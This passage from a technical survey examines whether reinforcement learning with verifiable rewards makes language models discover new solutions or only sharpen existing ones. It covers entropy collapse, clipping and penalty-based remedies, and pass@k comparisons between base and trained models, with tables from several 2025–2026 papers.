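The law's good fit doesn't prove that a model has to give up entropy to improve, although Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for reward. They warn that the law may not be universal, since other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data from another policy. They also attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in language models rather than to a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

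Later experiments mostly suggest that models don't have to trade entropy for accuracy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy fluctuated around that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. This shows that a model can improve without giving up entropy, but it doesn't refute the original law's fit, because that law describes runs without such interventions.

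The correlation between entropy and performance also varied by task. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and close to zero on MATH500. Its correlation with pass@64 was between 0.46 and 0.59 on three of the five mathematics benchmarks, so higher entropy was more consistently associated with coverage than with accuracy.

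*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The runs' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Excluding failed runs, the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighboring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases.

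Yu and colleagues point out that total entropy mixes several kinds of variety. A model loses entropy when it makes fewer kinds of mistakes or settles on one way of wording its solutions, but neither change removes a correct strategy. When they grouped correct solutions by method, however, they found that every trained model they could assess had lost some variety of method. Models that kept more methods tended to have better coverage at large $k$, but Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory, and they trained each model only once.

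Theoretical work also suggests that the law holds only under certain conditions. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version for the case where the optimal policy always succeeds and the learning rate follows a particular schedule. Liu derives a family of laws that replace $e^{H}$ with $e^{H/\kappa}$, where κ depends on how many strategies come close to the best one. Cui and colleagues' law is the case κ = 1.

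### Remedies as tests of the cause

If training loses diversity because it reinforces common solutions too strongly, correcting that imbalance should preserve diversity. It should also preserve coverage if coverage depends on that diversity. Researchers have tried several corrections.

**Raising the clipping limit.** At the usual clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.9 would reach 1 before it hit the limit. So in practice the limit restrains only rarer tokens. DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO, raises the upper limit. When Jin and colleagues raised it to 28%, entropy rose instead of collapsing. But when they removed clipping altogether, entropy still fell, though less than under the default setting, so clipping contributes to the collapse but isn't its only cause.

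The effect on accuracy was smaller. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives results from Cui and colleagues for the higher limit and for their own two methods. Clip-Cov drops the updates of some tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

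| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These figures do not include coverage at large $k$. Yu and colleagues measured it for the complete DAPO method, which makes other changes besides the higher clipping limit. Their 7-billion-parameter DAPO model had the best greedy accuracy on MATH500, at 77.2%, but its pass@64 of 92.6% was below KL-Cov's 94.0%. At this size, Clip-Cov's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses grew to the length limit. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that the higher clipping limit prevents entropy collapse but not the later stall in performance, and that such fixes can push entropy too high.

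**Relying on penalties.** In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split training into rewards for correct responses and penalties for wrong ones, and argued that penalties preserve diversity better. In expectation, the two should have the same effect. Rewards maximize the probability of a correct response and penalties minimize the probability of a wrong one, and since these probabilities add up to 1, both objectives have the same gradient.

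Rewarding correct responses and penalizing wrong ones differ in how much a single rollout changes the logits. In the example, rewarding one sampled A raises A's logit by 0.91 and lowers B's by 0.01, in units of the learning rate. Penalizing a sampled wrong response raises A's logit by 0.09 and B's by 0.01 if that response has the remaining 0.90 probability. Averaged over all rollouts, both methods widen the gap between A's and B's logits by 0.072 per rollout. Rewards are less frequent than penalties and change the logits more each time, so their effect depends more on which responses happen to be sampled.

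Xu and colleagues tested W-REINFORCE, the version from Zhu and colleagues that keeps the rewards but gives them much less weight than the penalties. They also tested their own method, AGPO, which relies mainly on penalties and gives larger rewards to correct responses on problems where few rollouts succeed. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found these values of pass@1 and pass@256:

| Method | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 |
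|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% / 96.7% | 25.0% / 74.4% | 13.9% / 70.0% |
| REINFORCE | 74.1% / 92.3% | 35.1% / 72.5% | 24.7% / 71.9% |
| GRPO | 76.2% / 94.7% | 37.5% / 72.0% | 28.4% / 73.3% |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.3% / 96.6% | 36.9% / 75.1% | 27.9% / 73.5% |
| AGPO | 77.2% / 96.6% | 38.6% / 75.3% | 30.1% / 76.8% |

The two penalty-heavy methods matched or nearly matched GRPO's accuracy gains and lost almost no coverage. On AIME 2024, all the trained models matched or beat the base model at 256 samples, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AGPO came closest to the base model's pass@256 but did not reach it.

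The comparison between REINFORCE and W-REINFORCE is the strongest evidence about the cause. Basic REINFORCE weights rewards and penalties equally, so its expected gradient points in the same direction as W-REINFORCE's. Yet its entropy fell almost to zero, and its pass@256 on MATH was more than 4 points lower than W-REINFORCE's. If the implementations otherwise match, the difference must come from the training process, including the chance effects of small groups, rather than from what the two methods maximize.

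Penalties can only remove wrong answers, so they work only if the base model already gives the right ones a reasonable probability. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if a group's responses have similar gradients and the failures dominate, the update lowers the probability of every response in the group, including the correct ones.

**Rewarding unlikely correct answers.** AGPO gives larger rewards on problems with few successes, so it would treat A and B alike when both appear in the same group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) distinguishes between correct responses within a group by reducing the reward for those that are already likely under the model. This works against the factor $\pi(y)$ in the ordinary gradient. In models trained to write formal proofs, which a program can check completely, the change improved pass@k over a wide range of $k$. This result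 is the most direct support for the claim that standard training neglects rare solutions because they are rare.

**Maximizing pass@k directly.** Training can also use pass@k as its objective in place of average reward. For a problem with success rate $p$, the gradient of pass@k equals the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. That factor is the same for every response to the problem, so A still gains nine times as fast as B. The new objective only changes how much each problem counts:

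| Objective | Weight at $p$ = 0.9 | Weight at $p$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 3.3 | 10 |
| Pass@10 | 0.00000001 | 9.1 |
| MaxRL, up to pass@16 | 1.1 | 15 |

Pass@10 gives the easy problem almost no weight, so updates for hard problems can lower the model's success rate on it without affecting the objective much. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that when the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 conflict, a small enough step that raises pass@k will lower pass@1. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) cites two studies that observed such a decline in pass@1.

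*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, which avoids this by combining pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. As the number of rollouts grows, its weight on a problem approaches $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that problem, so hard problems count for more but easy ones still matter. The paper reports that MaxRL beat or matched GRPO at both small and large $k$ in every setting it tested, and that extra samples raised the success rate up to 20 times as efficiently.

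Pass@k objectives don't correct the imbalance between A and B, so their benefit must come from spreading training effort across problems. *POPE* (2026) calls the competition between improving on problems that already yield reward and making progress on new ones "ray interference". MaxRL, like GRPO, gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail, however much weight the problem is given.

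### The cost of finding a rare solution

A solution has to appear in a rollout before training can reward it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* that a response with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ samples on average to appear once. When $p$ is very small, a group of $G$ rollouts has a chance of $1-(1-p)^G$, or roughly $Gp$, of containing a success, so doubling the group size roughly doubles the chance but still leaves it very small.

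If a problem like the earlier five-move proof has six steps, and the model again gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds with probability $0.1^6$, or once in a million tries. About one in 125,000 groups of 8 tries contains a success. Five correct steps followed by a mistake earn the same reward as six mistakes, so the reward doesn't show when the model was close.

Now suppose the model first trains on shorter tasks that each require one of these steps. It solves each task one time in ten, so a group of 8 attempts contains a success 57% of the time, and learning can begin. If training raises the success rate of every step to 50%, the model solves the full problem once in 64 tries. At 90% per step, it solves the full problem with probability $0.9^6$ = 0.53, and a group of 8 almost always contains a success.

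The final policy solves a problem that the base model would not have solved in a thousand samples, and probably not in a hundred thousand. This counts as discovery at those sampling budgets, although training never rewarded anything rarer than one in ten. The example assumes that the shorter tasks exist and that skills carry over to the longer problem. Curricula, which order training tasks by difficulty, rely on both assumptions.

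Sampling more rollouts per problem is a less effective way to explore. Lee and colleagues used GRPO with different group sizes to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an already fine-tuned model. Average pass@1 over five benchmarks rose from 40.2% before training to 45.4% with 8 rollouts per problem, 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32, but was only 45.1% with 64. The run with 64 rollouts used about eight times as many tokens as the run with 8. The compute needed for sampling explains the diminishing returns but not the final drop, which the researchers treat as a sign of instability.

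Adding a short hint, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to some of the training prompts gave 48.9% from 8 rollouts. A hint makes the model more likely to try an approach it would rarely choose, and an extra loss term trains it to produce the successful solutions without the hint. The hints came from another model, GPT-4o mini, so the search did not depend only on what the trained model would have tried by itself.

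Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a lower bound on the computation needed for exploration in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They study algorithms that interact with a language model by sampling from it, in a simplified setting where logits are linear in the model's parameters. They define coverage by how much probability the base model gives to near-optimal responses, which is different from pass@k. They show that an algorithm can need only a few reward labels even when coverage is poor, but that its running time must still grow as coverage worsens. So although Huang and colleagues found that deliberate exploration could remove the need for good coverage, poor coverage still increases the computation required.

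In the six-step example, the base model gives each step a probability of one in ten and the whole solution a probability of one in a million. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm that explores one step at a time needs the base model to cover only the individual steps, rather than the whole solution. This makes the bound much less restrictive.

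## Comparing trained models with their base models over many attempts

Suppose a benchmark contains one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem with probability 0.5 and the hard one with probability 0.01. After RLVR, the model solves the easy problem with probability 0.95 and never solves the hard one. Coverage then depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
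|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |

The coverage curves cross, with the trained model ahead up to k = 4 and the base model ahead from k = 5. Training helped a lot on the easy problem, but both models almost always solve it within a few attempts. After that, the difference in their coverage comes only from the hard problem.

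Many published models show this pattern. Whether it supports the sharpening interpretation depends on how results changed on individual problems and whether the base model's successes after many attempts are real solutions.

### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they started from four models that had only been pretrained: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The open-source project SimpleRLZoo had trained each with GRPO on the MATH training set and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models with strong results on AIME 2024. In coding, they started from two fine-tuned models, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For visual reasoning,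 they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, on geometry problems.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and in most tests could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers set the temperature to 0.6 and used top-p sampling to restrict each draw to the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. They drew 128 responses per problem on some mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME 2024. At the right-hand end of each curve, $k$ equals the number of responses drawn, so the estimate is the share of problems with at least one correct response.

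With few attempts per problem (small $k$), the trained models led on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k$ = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model overtook the trained model despite starting nearly 30 points behind. The results were similar for coding and visual reasoning. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained, more Minerva problems had success rates near 1, fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and more were never solved.

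Published models differ in their data and training recipes, so the researchers also ran their own experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They split a set of competition problems, Omni-MATH-Rule, into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and used MATH500 as a more distant test. GRPO ran with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. These are the values of pass@1 and pass@256:

| Model | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
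|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

The rise in pass@1 highlighted in the paper, from 26.1% to 42.5%, occurred on the training problems between steps 150 and 450. Over the same steps, pass@256 fell on all three sets. The fall on the training problems matters most for theory, because the unrestricted optimal policy cannot have a lower pass@k than the base model on those problems. Measured from the start of training, that fall is 2.9 points, or about 58 of the 2,000 problems.

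By step 150, pass@1 on the held-out problems had risen by 14.9 points, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4. With 128 problems per step, the full run passed through the training set almost 29 times, so most of the lost coverage came from training on problems the model had already seen many times.

Yue and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other algorithms: PPO, RLOO, Reinforce++, ReMax and DAPO. For each algorithm, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and called the difference the sampling efficiency gap. The gap would be zero if one attempt by the trained model did as well as 256 by the base model. In the paper's table of results, the gap on the held-out problems ranges from 41.0 to 45.3 points across all six algorithms. It is smaller elsewhere, at 35.8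 points for DAPO on the training problems and 21 to 23 points for every algorithm on MATH500.

The researchers conclude that current algorithms are far from optimal. But their measure of the gap assumes that the trained model should always solve any problem the base model solves once in 256 tries, and no theorem guarantees that for problems outside the training set. The same table weakens the claim that base models always do better at large $k$. At 256 attempts, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500, though by at most 1.2 points, and PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ narrowly beat it on the held-out problems.

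### Temperature, penalties and group size

If the trained model loses coverage only because its outputs are less random, a higher temperature should restore it. The sampling settings could also exaggerate the loss. For example, a solution might depend on a token with a probability of 0.2, competing with one at 0.8. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the first token's probability to 0.09. If training halves its original probability to 0.1, the same temperature lowers it to 0.025. The other token's probability then exceeds 95%, so the top-p rule discards the first token, reducing its probability to zero.

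Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, another competition benchmark, this required a temperature of 0.9, which would keep the token in the example. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains at most part of the loss. The base model did worse at temperatures above 1, where its text became less coherent, so its lead does not come from extra randomness alone.

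Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is the opposite of what the penalty is meant to do. However, a penalty this weak barely restrains the optimal policy, and one run provides little evidence about KL penalties in general.

Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 gave a higher pass@128, but the base model still overtook the trained one. The extra rollouts required more computation, so the researchers stopped that run after 220 steps, before it had converged. Coverage in their main run was also higher early in training, so some of the apparent benefit of more rollouts may come from stopping early.

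The researchers attribute the limit to the model's reliance on its pretraining to find any reward. Responses far from what the base model would write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps reinforcing familiar ones. The researchers suggest overcoming this with better exploration and with agents that learn from many turns of interaction.

### Whether the base model already writes the same solutions

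Yue and colleagues also claim that all the reasoning paths the trained models use are already in the base model's distribution. As one piece of evidence, they list the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model did not solve.

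The other evidence comes from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. If the model gives a response of $T$ tokens a total probability of $P$, the perplexity is $P^{-1/T}$. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. The researchers picked two AIME problems at random, drew 16 responses per problem from each model, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses.

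Two problems are a small sample for a claim about all reasoning paths. Also, a response can have ordinary perplexity even if it contains a combination of steps that the base model almost never produces. In a 1,000-token solution with five decisive tokens, lowering the base model's probability for each of those five from 1 to 0.1 raises perplexity by only about 1% but makes the solution 100,000 times less likely.

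### Exact support and empirical support

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question using the two notions of support. The February 2026 version includes a theorem about exact support, which a later version omits. Under this theorem, every correct response with nonzero probability under the trained policy also has nonzero probability under the base model. The proof is that the model never samples a response with zero probability, so no update reinforces it and its probability stays at zero.

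The theorem places no constraint on what a softmax model can become through training, because the model's exact support already includes every finite response. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-probability case rarely arises. They also derived a corollary that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as $k$ grows without limit. If no response has zero probability, both models' pass@k approaches 1 on every problem that has a correct response, so curves that have crossed must eventually converge again.

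The same version contains a second theorem, which claims that training cannot raise a response's probability from below a small threshold ε to above it. The proof assumes that a response this rare never appears as a rewarded sample, and that penalties on other responses can multiply its probability by at most $e^{2\eta TK}$, where η is the learning rate, $T$ the length in tokens and $K$ the number of updates. For 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and η = 0.001, that factor is $e^{2000}$, so the bound rules nothing out. The first assumption also fails, because the policy changes during training and a response that was too rare at the start may become common enough to sample later.

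The paper's measurements are more informative than its theorems. Wu and colleagues sampled each base model and its trained version up to 8,192 times per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 times in other subjects, and recorded which problems each solved at least once. If 8,192 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about one in 2,700. Most of the base models here had already learned from another model's reasoning. ProRL-1.5B, for example, is the product of an unusually long RLVR run that started from a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts:

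| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Base failures gained | Base successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
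| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| OVR-7B (visual) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, and Wu and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly preserves what the base model can solve and rarely adds to it. The totals support that conclusion, but the base models had already solved most of the problems, so the trained models had far fewer to gain than to lose. In six of the eight rows, the trained model solved a larger share of the problems the base model had failed than it lost of those the base model had solved. For these models at least, gains were rare partly because few unsolved problems remained.

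Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If two models each solve a problem once in 8,192 tries on average, there is a 23% chance that only the base model solves it in a test of 8,192 tries, and the same chance that only the trained model does. Chance therefore adds about equally to the gains and the losses. It could easily explain the gap between Phi4-Reason-Plus's 23 losses and 16 gains, but it cannot explain the gap between ProRL's 163 losses and 36 gains.

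The comparison also depends on the kind of problem. ProRL version 1 lost 26 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and gained 3. Over 2,048 attempts at a factual question, a base model whose answers vary widely may hit on the right one by chance, so these losses don't necessarily mean that the trained model reasons worse. The totals also leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that ProRL had trained on. Its clearest gains were on these puzzles, including tasks in graph coloring and in transforming rows of digits.

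Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for these gains. Training may have combined skills that the base model had but seldom used together correctly, as in the earlier example of the multi-step proof. Or it may have taught the model to write its answers in the form the verifier expected. The base model often gave a fraction or a list in a different notation, so the researchers clarified the prompts and made the answer checker more tolerant. They measured the gains after these changes, so formatting is unlikely to explain all of them. ProRL's developers claim considerably more for their model.

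The paper also reports that ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Wu and colleagues interpret the fall as convergence on a narrower set of solutions. But a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so answer entropy falls when wrong answers become rarer, and it doesn't measure how many different methods lead to the correct one.

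### The contrast with training on written solutions

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's responses, produces a different curve. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Oat-Zero-7B, trained from it with RLVR, and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every $k$. The researchers take this as proof that distillation, unlike RLVR, introduces new reasoning patterns.

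A controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and by DAPO. Across six mathematics benchmarks with 256 samples per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 101 problems that the base model did not, and failed on 50 that the base model solved. For the DAPO model, those numbers were 48 and 112. The DAPO model was more accurate on a single try, scoring 85.0% on MATH500 compared with 78.2% for the fine-tuned model.

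The researchers attribute the difference to the training objective because they held the data and settings fixed, but the two methods also gave the model different information. Fine-tuning used complete solutions, whereas DAPO used only feedback on whether the model's own answers were correct. For that reason alone, we would expect fewer new solutions from DAPO. The DAPO-trained model still solved 48 new problems without being shown a solution, about a sixth of those the base model had missed. The distillation result is also harder to interpret because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Some of the patterns the student acquired may have come from RLVR on a larger model.

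### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model's successes at large $k$ may include lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would be right at least once on about 64% of problems. A model guesses better than random because it can usually rule out most of the range.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the chain of thought (CoT), the working a model writes before its answer, is accurate and complete. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the working, and checked some of its judgments by hand. They compared DAPO-32B with its pretrained base, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model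 caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024.

If the judge is reliable, this result is evidence against the crossing and also evidence for discovery. The trained model can lead at 1,024 attempts only if, on some problems, it is more likely than the base model to write a sound solution within that many attempts. Any of those problems for which the base model writes no sound solution in 1,024 attempts counts as a discovery at that budget.

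The judge's mistakes matter more as $K$ grows. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer through bad working 50 times in 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such responses. The chance that at least one passes is then 64%. Errors of this kind favor whichever model guesses more, probably the base model, so the trained model's true lead would be larger than the measured one. The opposite error, rejecting sound but terse working as incomplete, would lower the score of a base model that skips steps.

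Wen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a response has correct working, $u$ the probability of a right answer given correct working, and $v$ the probability of a right answer given incorrect working. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(u-v)}{\sigma}\ \text{for correct working}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(u-v)}{\sigma}\ \text{for incorrect working}$$

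where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If good working leads to right answers more often than bad working does, so that $u > v$, training favors good working on average. For $p_c$ = 0.2, $u$ = 0.9 and $v$ = 0.1, the average advantages are +1.46 and −0.36.

These are averages, and in the same example a response that reaches the right answer through bad working has an advantage of +1.69, the same as one with sound working. The theorem also applies only if some samples already contain correct working. It then predicts that correct working becomes more common, which is sharpening applied to reasoning instead of answers. This gives a reason to expect trained models to make fewer lucky guesses, but it doesn't imply that they find new solutions.

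Yue and colleagues hand-checked solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23, so lucky answers did not give the base model an advantage here. However, GSM8K is easy, and the base model's advantage is more suspect on hard competition problems.

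For AIME 2024, the researchers first asked the base model for answers without any working and removed the problems it occasionally got right, since this suggested they could be guessed. The curves showed a similar trend on the remaining 18 problems. The base model solved 7 of the hardest of these. The researchers found sound working for 5 and none for another, and they could not classify the last because its working skipped steps. The trained model solved 6, with sound working for 4. These numbers are too small to settle whether the base model would keep its lead on AIME if only answers with sound working counted.

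The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct working, but one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The response adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are too low by 100, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer of 73. A reader looking for the right method could reasonably accept this solution, but it should fail under the definition used by Wen and colleagues.

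Programming provides a better test because guessing rarely works there. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models also caught up with trained models in coding. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL lost 21 problems and gained 10 on one version of LiveCodeBench. On a later version, AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost only two problems and gained one. Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on that later version for $K$ up to 1,024. Guessing may well inflate the base model's lead in mathematics, especially on AIME, but it cannot fully explain why trained models fall behind.

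### New solutions behind a falling total

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that coverage falls but dispute that the model has learned nothing new. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set, with 8 rollouts per problem, and tracked the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell.

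Some of that movement would occur without any training. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256. Sampling the base model again would show how many problems are newly solved by chance alone.

To explain the losses, Chen and colleagues sort problems by how many of the 8 rollouts succeed. If a problem's true success rate is 1/8, its pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1, so training on it cannot meaningfully raise pass@256 but can still make the model narrower. The researchers call this overtraining and argue that most updates in ordinary RLVR fit that description from the first epoch. As training went on, problems with 7 or 8 successes grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight, leaving little room to improve even pass@1. From epoch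 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A model can solve a problem once in 8 attempts even if its true success rate is far below 1/8. If the true rate is 0.001, about 0.8% of groups of 8 attempts will contain a success, and pass@256 is only 23%. An update from one of these rare successes could expand coverage. The researchers argue that any problem likely enough to be solved once in 8 attempts is already saturated, which is true of most such problems but not all.

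They tested their account by restricting training to one group of problems at a time. In one run, the model trained only on problems where all 8 of its current rollouts failed, so the selection changed as the model did. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems, because equal rewards give zero advantages. But they scored wrong responses at −1, so every update moved probability away from the failed responses and toward all others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with some successes lowered it, and the decline was larger for problems with more successes.

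Restricting the data also changes how many updates the model receives and whether they are rewards or penalties, so the experiment does not isolate the choice of problems. Fewer or gentler updates could explain a smaller decline but don't readily explain a rise above the base model, so this run is better evidence for new solutions than the tracking of individual problems. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that methods relying mainly on penalties preserve coverage.

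A training run by Wu and colleagues shows the same sequence of gains followed by losses. They applied DAPO to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it at regular intervals on 675 olympiad problems, with 256 samples per problem. At step 60, the model solved 16 problems that it hadn't solved before the run, but failed 24 that it had. At step 300, the gains had shrunk to 5 and the losses had grown to 61. Comparing only the base model and the final checkpoint would have left out most of the problems that the model could briefly solve.

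### What a crossing implies about individual problems

Coverage can fall only if the success rate on some problem falls, so a crossing too large to be sampling error proves that training made the model worse on at least one problem. The model may still be able to solve that problem. If its success rate falls from 0.02 to 0.001, pass@256 drops from 99% to 23%, but the model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 10,000 attempts. Whether a problem counts as lost or discovered therefore depends on the number of samples.

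Nor does a crossing rule out discovery. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 problems, and that training changes the success rates as follows:

| Problems | Base success rate | Trained success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

Pass@1 rises from 30.4% to 59.2%, and coverage at 256 attempts falls from 79.9% to 74.9%. The curves cross, yet the trained model solves five problems that the base model never does. Curves that didn't cross would be just as ambiguous. If training had only raised the twenty success rates of 0.02 to 0.5, the trained model would have scored higher at every $k$ without solving any problem that the base model couldn't.

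Problem-by-problem counts avoid this ambiguity. Of the 2,436 benchmark problems that ProRL version 1 solved, its base model had also solved 2,400, or 98.5%, with the same budget of thousands of attempts per problem. These counts don't show whether the two models used the same methods, because pass@k records only whether at least one response was correct. If both models solved a problem but the trained model used a method its base model never uses, the problem would still count as solved by both.

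## Recovering the gains from the base model with small interventions

Researchers can also test what RLVR adds by changing the base model's weights little or not at all and measuring how much of the improvement a small intervention reproduces. If the intervention contains no information about any particular problem, the model must solve the problems with abilities it already had. A failed intervention proves much less, because a different one might have worked.

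### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of every response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a period followed by a blank line, with the period completing the last sentence of the prompt, and the second was the word "Okay". Pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the institute's own RL-trained version of the model.

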